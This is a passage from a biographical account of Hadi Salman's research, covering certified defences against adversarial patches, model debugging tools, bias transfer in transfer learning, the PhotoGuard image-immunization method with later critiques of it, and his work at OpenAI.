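A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square tiles and turns each tile into a token, a list of numbers that also records the tile's position. In every layer, all the tokens can exchange information directly. Salman and his co-authors could therefore delete the tokens of the blacked-out tiles and give the transformer only the visible ones. This suits the task better and saves most of the computation.

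Salman and colleagues used a ResNet to certify 18.3% of ImageNet images against a sticker covering 2% of the picture. A transformer of similar size raised that to 31.6%, and a larger one to 38.3%. The best earlier defence had certified 26.0%, but it had to be tuned to that sticker size and gave no guarantee against larger ones.

Accuracy on untouched images improved as well. Wider strips are easier to recognise, but a sticker also touches more of them. Widening the strips to 37 pixels with the larger transformer raised its ordinary accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2% and left the certified share almost unchanged, at 38.2%. The team compared this accuracy with that of an undefended ResNet, which scores 76.1%, about three points higher. A more direct comparison is with the same transformer without the defence, which scores 81.8%, so the defence lowers accuracy by nearly nine points.

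The smoothed ResNet took 149.5 seconds for a batch of 1,024 images, and the transformer of similar size took 14. When the larger transformer used only every tenth strip, it took 3.2 seconds and still certified 36.9% of images. An undefended ResNet takes 0.67 seconds, so the defence went from about 200 times slower than ordinary classification to about five times slower.

### Finding out why a model fails

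Leaving out part of an image also helps explain why a network gave a particular answer. LIME, a popular explanation tool, hides different regions of an image, records how the prediction changes, and gives a high score to regions whose absence matters. Because a region can't actually be removed from an image, users normally black it out.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), equal first authors Jain and Salman, with Wong and other colleagues, found that the black squares themselves change a model's predictions. When the team blacked out random squares of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet began to label the photographs "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Once a quarter of the picture was gone, most of the ResNet's wrong labels were unrelated to the original subject. The team then ran LIME with eight fill colours instead of black alone. For the ResNet, the explanations from any two colours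 agreed little more than random explanations would.

A transformer that drops the hidden tokens has no fill colour, so its explanations agree automatically, but agreement alone does not show that they are right. Jain and colleagues also removed the regions that LIME had scored highest and counted how often the prediction changed. With the transformer, this changed more predictions than removing random regions did, but with the ResNet the choice of regions made no difference. Training the ResNet on images with half the squares blacked out also fixed the problem, but the explanations are then of a different network from the one that made the mistake.

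Hiding regions explains a network's answer for a single photograph. Finding the conditions in which a network fails requires many pictures of the same object that differ in a controlled way. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) introduced software that renders such pictures. A user supplies three-dimensional models of objects and chooses what to vary, such as the pose, background, texture or zoom. The software renders the combinations, runs the classifier on them and reports where it goes wrong. Guillaume Leclerc, Salman and Ilyas were equal first authors, and their co-authors included Kapoor, Vemprala, Greg Yang and Pengchuan Zhang from Microsoft.

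In one experiment, the classifier did worse on a coffee mug when the inside was visible. The team suspected this was because mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they wrote an extension that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The prediction stayed the same regardless of the liquid from only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was the most likely answer when the mug held coffee.

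Failures in a simulator matter only if they also happen in reality, so Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt some of their rendered scenes in a real studio. For each of several objects, they chose five scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. The classifier's success or failure on the photographs matched the simulation 85% of the time. Chance agreement would have been about 50%, because the classifier had failed on half the rendered scenes. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, perhaps because the software did not reproduce their surfaces well enough.

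### What a model brings from its first dataset

The mug classifier had learned this behavior from ImageNet, and many people build other models from networks trained on ImageNet. Two papers from July 2022 examined what carries over from such a network. They return to the subject of Salman's first paper with the group, but consider harm as well as benefit.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, asked whether someone who carefully balances a small dataset can still end up with a biased model. Salman, Jain, Ilyas and Engstrom were equal first authors. A simple linear model shows how it can happen. Suppose the model has weights w and predicts σ(w·x), where σ turns the score into a probability. Training on an example x_i with label y_i changes the weights along the gradient

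$$\nabla \ell_w(x_i, y_i) = \left(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\right) x_i$$

which always points along x_i itself. If a feature never occurs in the new data, no step of training can alter the weight that the model gives to it. Whatever the model learned about that feature from the first dataset stays in place.

To test this in real networks, the team added a small yellow square to some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog classes and trained a network on the result. They then adapted the network to other datasets without yellow squares. Adding the square to a test image still caused mistakes, and it caused more when the adaptation had changed only the last layer than when it had changed every layer. Surprisingly, the number of dog pictures with the square made no clear difference to the final model.

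The obvious remedy is to put yellow squares on images of every class in the new dataset, so that the square doesn't predict the class. This removed the bias when training could change every layer, but not when it could change only the last one. Training only the last layer takes less computation, and robust networks had shown their largest gains with this form of transfer learning, but it also makes planted biases hardest to remove.

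Biases that nobody planted also transferred. When Salman and colleagues drew a yellow circle on CIFAR-10 images, it shifted the predictions of networks pre-trained on ImageNet, where a yellow circle suggests a tennis ball. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, were not sensitive to it.

If parts of the first dataset do harm, one could leave them out. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, worked out which parts those are. Jain, Salman and Alaa Khaddaj were equal first authors. Removing one class at a time tells one little, because ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog and the loss of a single breed hardly matters. Instead, the team trained 7,540 models, each on a random selection S of the classes, and adapted them to the new task. The influence of a class C on a test image t is then

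$$\text{Infl}[C \to t] = \mathbb{E}_S\big[f(t;S) \mid C \subset S\big] - \mathbb{E}_S\big[f(t;S) \mid C \not\subset S\big]$$

where f(t;S) is the probability that a model trained on S gives to the correct answer. In words, it is the average result of the models that saw the class minus the average result of those that didn't.

The most helpful ImageNet classes for CIFAR-10, which contains frogs and horses, included "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse", while "bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" were among the harmful ones. Dropping the most harmful classes raised accuracy from 81.16% to 83.64% with only the last layer retrained. The gain was about four points on a dataset of pet breeds, and there was none on flowers. Picking the relevant classes by hand gave 75.53% on CIFAR-10, worse than using all of ImageNet.

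Training thousands of models is a lot of work for two or three points of accuracy, and the method is probably more useful for diagnosis. Models kept labelling one photograph of a dog as a horse. Jain and colleagues traced the error to ImageNet's "sorrel horse" class, and models trained without that class got the photograph right more often. They also measured the influence of single ImageNet pictures. A photograph of a flying lawnmower made models worse at recognising a similarly shaped aeroplane. The most helpful pictures often reflected leakage, an overlap between ImageNet's training images and the CIFAR-10 test set, so some of the apparent benefit of starting from ImageNet may come from models having already seen test images.

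## PhotoGuard, the doctorate and OpenAI, 2022 to 2026

In August 2022, a month after the two transfer-learning papers, the image generator Stable Diffusion became free for anyone to download. It is a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step. It can also edit a photograph by following a short written instruction. Until then, making a convincing fake had usually required some skill with software such as Photoshop.

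In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), Salman and colleagues proposed that people "immunize" their photographs before posting them online by adding a barely visible perturbation that makes a diffusion model produce poor edits. Salman, Alaa Khaddaj and Guillaume Leclerc were equal first authors, with Ilyas and Mądry as co-authors, and the team released the software as PhotoGuard. They hoped to make fakes take more effort, though they did not expect to stop a determined forger, who could still use Photoshop. They presented the work as a talk at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning.

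### Two attacks on an image editor

Stable Diffusion does most of its work on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder ℰ turns the image x into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent, z₀ = ℰ(x). The model then mixes in noise over many steps:

$$z_{t+1} = a_t z_t + b_t \varepsilon_t$$

Here ε_t is fresh Gaussian noise, and a_t and b_t set the proportions of the mixture. A denoising network, guided by the user's text, removes the noise step by step, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. The model generates a new image from pure noise, but it edits a photograph by starting from that photograph's noisy latent, so the result keeps much of the original. The user can also mark a region, such as a face, that must stay unchanged.

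PhotoGuard offers two ways of disrupting this process. The simpler one, the encoder attack, looks for a perturbation that makes the encoder mistake the photograph for something else:

$$\delta_{\text{encoder}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{targ}} \big\|_2^2$$

The target z_targ can be the latent of a plain grey image. A person still sees the photograph, but the model starts its edit from a latent close to that of the grey image.

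The text still guides the edit, however. In one example, the team took a photograph of two men watching tennis, marked their heads as fixed and asked for two men at a wedding. After the encoder attack, the model still drew two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws. The diffusion attack tries to cancel the effect of the text as well, by choosing the perturbation according to the finished picture:

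$$\delta_{\text{diffusion}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{targ}} \big\|_2^2$$

The function f stands for the whole editing process, and x_targ is again something useless, such as a grey image. With this perturbation, the wedding suits disappeared.

The diffusion attack needs far more computation than the encoder attack. Both use PGD, but in the diffusion attack the gradient has to pass back through the denoising steps. The team used 100 steps to make an edit, and passing the gradient through all of them took more memory than the 40 gigabytes on their largest graphics processor. They therefore calculated the gradient through only a few steps, four according to *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein, 2023). The resulting perturbations were still more disruptive than those of the encoder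 attack.

For both attacks, the team ran 200 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, twice the limit Mądry's group had used on CIFAR-10. They meant this limit to be large enough to disturb the model but too small to notice. However, according to *DCT Shield* (2025), a paper on a competing method, the noise from such methods often forms noticeable patterns.

### Measuring a spoiled edit

The team tested PhotoGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They made 60 edits of photographs, repeated them on immunized copies, and measured how much the results differed. As a control, they repeated the edits on copies with random noise of the same strength.

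| Perturbation | FID (higher = more different) | SSIM (lower = more different) | PSNR (lower = more different) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.57 | 0.75 | 19.21 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 | 14.91 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 | 13.58 |

FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures, SSIM compares the structure of two pictures, and PSNR compares them pixel by pixel. Identical pictures have an SSIM of 1, but even harmless random noise lowered it to 0.75. The diffusion attack therefore accounts for the drop from 0.75 to 0.50.

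These measures show that immunization changes the edit, but a different edit may be just as convincing a fake. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (2025) raises this objection to the whole line of research, since comparing pixels does not reveal whether the edit follows the instruction. Salman and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and found that edits matched their instructions less well after the diffusion attack. They also printed many of the edits, which often look plainly wrong. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) evaluates PhotoGuard and two similar tools more directly, by whether someone editing a protected photograph gets a realistic picture that follows the instruction.

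A diffusion model gives a different result for each random seed, so the team first searched for a seed that produced a realistic edit of the original photograph, then used the same seed on the immunized copy. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of the perturbation, but a real forger could try many seeds on the immunized copy and keep the best result. The experiment doesn't measure how often that would work.

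### Asking developers to help

In the paper, Salman and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses of the method. Cropping, rotating or filtering the picture might weaken the perturbation, although they expected existing research on durable adversarial examples to help with that. A perturbation made for one model also might not work on the next.

To address this, they proposed that developers offer a service that immunizes photographs against their own models. Whenever a developer trained a new model, it would plant the existing perturbations in it as backdoors, so that the new model also failed on pictures immunized years earlier. People who make adversarial examples usually work against a model's developer, but here the developer would make them itself and could keep its models vulnerable on purpose.

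Salman argued for this publicly in *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation*, an article that MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science published at the end of July 2023. He warned of faked disasters that could move markets and altered personal photographs used for blackmail. Even when someone exposes a fake, he said, the harm to a victim's reputation, feelings or finances has often already happened. He wanted policymakers to consider requiring companies to protect users' data from such manipulation, and suggested that developers' services could automatically add perturbations to users' images. He also called for model developers, social media platforms and policymakers to work together. He acknowledged that "much work is needed to make this protection practical."

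Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, told MIT EECS that developers had strong incentives to offer immunization and that the law might one day require it. But he called durable protection "a hard open problem", because the perturbation would have to withstand motivated opponents who might soon have better models. The backdoor proposal solves this only for models from companies that take part. A forger could use a model from a company that doesn't, or an open model whose backdoor somebody has removed by further training.

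### How the protection held up

The first serious criticism had come in April 2023, two months after the paper. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues at the University of Maryland found that ordinary JPEG compression defeated the protection from both of PhotoGuard's attacks, even against the version of Stable Diffusion it was designed for. They showed only a small set of example pictures, so their evidence gives no failure rate, and the perturbation did withstand rotation, mirroring and blurring. The weakness still matters because people routinely compress photographs for harmless reasons. *DCT Shield* reports the same problem for later methods, and finds that a stronger perturbation resists compression better but makes the picture noisier.

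Sandoval-Segura and colleagues accepted that one could design perturbations to survive JPEG, but doubted that this would make immunization secure. An attacker trying to fool a classifier usually moves last, after the defender has fixed the model. Immunization reverses this order, because the owner publishes a photograph once and the forger can then try every existing tool and wait for new ones. The researchers also argued that some way of recovering the content must exist, since people can still see what is in an immunized picture. This argument is weaker against PhotoGuard, which was only meant to make faking harder and could still do so if the recovery method were itself difficult to use. But JPEG compression takes almost no effort, so the JPEG result counts even against that modest aim.

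In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested the same idea with people as judges. Tramèr was a co-author, as was Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break seven published defences in the 2018 audit. The team studied Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, three tools meant to stop people from training a model to imitate an artist's style. Paid annotators saw pairs of pictures, one from a model trained on protected art and one from a model trained on unprotected art, and chose the better. If a protection had no effect, they would choose the picture based on protected art half the time. When the team used the most effective way round the protections, annotators chose that picture more than 40% of the time for each tool, taking the median across ten artists. With Glaze, they chose it 30% of the time even when nobody had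 tried to get round the protection.

The annotators weren't artists, because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' limits. The study also did not include PhotoGuard, and training a model on a collection of paintings is a different task from editing one photograph. But Glaze and Mist disturb the encoder much as PhotoGuard's simpler attack does, and in both cases the image is protected first and an attacker can respond afterwards. After Hönig and colleagues reported their results, the makers of Glaze released a version that resists the methods in the study, but art that people had already published with older versions remained exposed.

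By 2026, the best-known image editors were commercial services whose models outsiders cannot inspect. PhotoGuard needs gradients from the model it protects against, so users who want protection from these services have to compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it transfers. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026), including Cho-Jui Hsieh, Salman's co-author on the convex relaxation barrier paper, measured how well this works. They made perturbations on an open model from the Flux family, with PhotoGuard's usual limit of 16/255, and submitted the perturbed pictures to three commercial editors. The table gives the percentage of edits that failed.

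| Method | GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Google) | Grok Imagine (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | 7.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 12.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| MIRAGE | 100.0 | 88.5 | 94.0 |

Nasery and colleagues' encoder attack differs slightly from the original, since it pushes the latent away from that of the photograph instead of towards that of a grey image. An AI model judged whether PhotoGuard had spoiled an edit, so the small percentages are approximate, but two methods designed to transfer better did hardly any better. Nasery and colleagues note that PhotoGuard works well against open models, and in their examples the perturbations spoiled edits made with Flux, but the protection failed to transfer to other companies' models. The test therefore doesn't settle whether Salman's proposal would work, because a developer that immunized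 pictures against its own model would have the gradients it needed.

MIRAGE targets the check for forbidden content that commercial services run on each uploaded picture, rather than the editing model. It adds a perturbation that makes an innocent photograph look forbidden, so the service refuses to edit it. This transfers much better, but the defender still has the disadvantage of moving first. In a test with 48 photographs, an attacker with open models similar to the defender's cut the refusal rate to between 6.2% and 10.5%, with some loss of picture quality.

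Open editors have changed as well, and many now use a diffusion transformer, which divides the photograph, the instruction and the unfinished picture into tokens and processes them together. In *Copying As Defense* (2026), Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues adapted PhotoGuard and other methods to two of these editors. Without protection, 81.4% of edits succeeded. The older method that performed best on average, which was not PhotoGuard, cut this to 43.0%.

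That method makes the editor attend less to the photograph, and Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the editor can then draw what the text describes. PhotoGuard's encoder attack had shown a similar weakness in 2023, when the wedding suits still appeared. Abdel Magid and colleagues' own method makes the editor attend so strongly to the photograph that the editor copies the image instead of changing it, and only 24.0% of edits succeeded. The researchers call protection "a moving target" because each new kind of editor may need a new kind of perturbation.

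*BlurGuard* (2025) points out that no perturbation method, including its own, helps once an unprotected copy of the photograph is in circulation. It suggests that developers could build safeguards into the editing models, such as blocking unverified users, and that some of the problem needs governance instead of technology. Salman and his co-authors had similarly written in 2023 that immunization needs developers' cooperation to be fully effective.

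### The doctorate

PhotoGuard became part of Salman's doctoral thesis, *Towards ML Models That We Can Deploy Confidently*, which MIT dates to September 2023. Salman (2023) divides his work into two parts. One covers defending against adversarial patches, then using adversarial perturbations to make objects easier to recognise, protect photographs from editing and improve transfer learning. The other examines why models fail, and covers models that are easier to debug, software for diagnosing their mistakes, and how a model can inherit biases from the data it was first trained on.

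The thesis includes work he began at Microsoft, such as the unadversarial examples. Its abstract does not mention his two 2019 papers on the convex relaxation barrier and randomized smoothing, although the patch defence also produces robustness certificates. According to MIT CSAIL's *Thesis Defense* notice, the committee was Mądry, the theoretical computer scientist Costis Daskalakis and the computer vision researcher Antonio Torralba.

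### OpenAI

Salman writes on his home page that he started at OpenAI in June 2023, and describes his work there as "LLMs + Reasoning" (LLMs are large language models). MIT still called him a graduate student in its article on PhotoGuard at the end of July, so he probably started the job before formally finishing his doctorate.

The clearest record of his work at OpenAI is the list of credits for o1, which the company released in preview in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason through problems at length before answering. Its results in mathematics and programming improved with more of this training and with more time to reason about each question, so developers had a way to improve answers besides training larger models.

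OpenAI lists Salman among the 47 core contributors to o1's reasoning research, a rank below the 21 foundational contributors. He is not in any of the separate lists for safety research, evaluations of dangerous capabilities or attempts to make the model misbehave. OpenAI doesn't specify what each person did. It also lists him as a contributor to gpt-oss, a pair of language models it released in August 2025 for anyone to download and run.

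Several people from his earlier career appear in the same credits. Like Salman, Dimitris Tsipras, a co-author of the 2017 paper on adversarial training, and Shibani Santurkar, another former student of Mądry's, are core contributors to o1's reasoning research. Leclerc and Saachi Jain are in the larger group of contributors, and Jain is also one of o1's safety leads. Mądry is listed among the leaders of both the reasoning and the safety work. He had previously been OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for assessing and preparing for severe risks from its models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI moved him in 2024 to a role related to reasoning that also involved safety. Salman and Sébastien Bubeck, his co-author on randomized smoothing at Microsoft, both contributed to gpt-oss.

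In early 2026, Salman's home page gave his position as research lead. Outside OpenAI, he founded the Global Lebanese AI Slack group, an online network for Lebanese people working or interested in AI. In August 2025 he became an associate member of the board of LebNet, where his role is to help design early-career programmes and to strengthen connections across the organisation's network.
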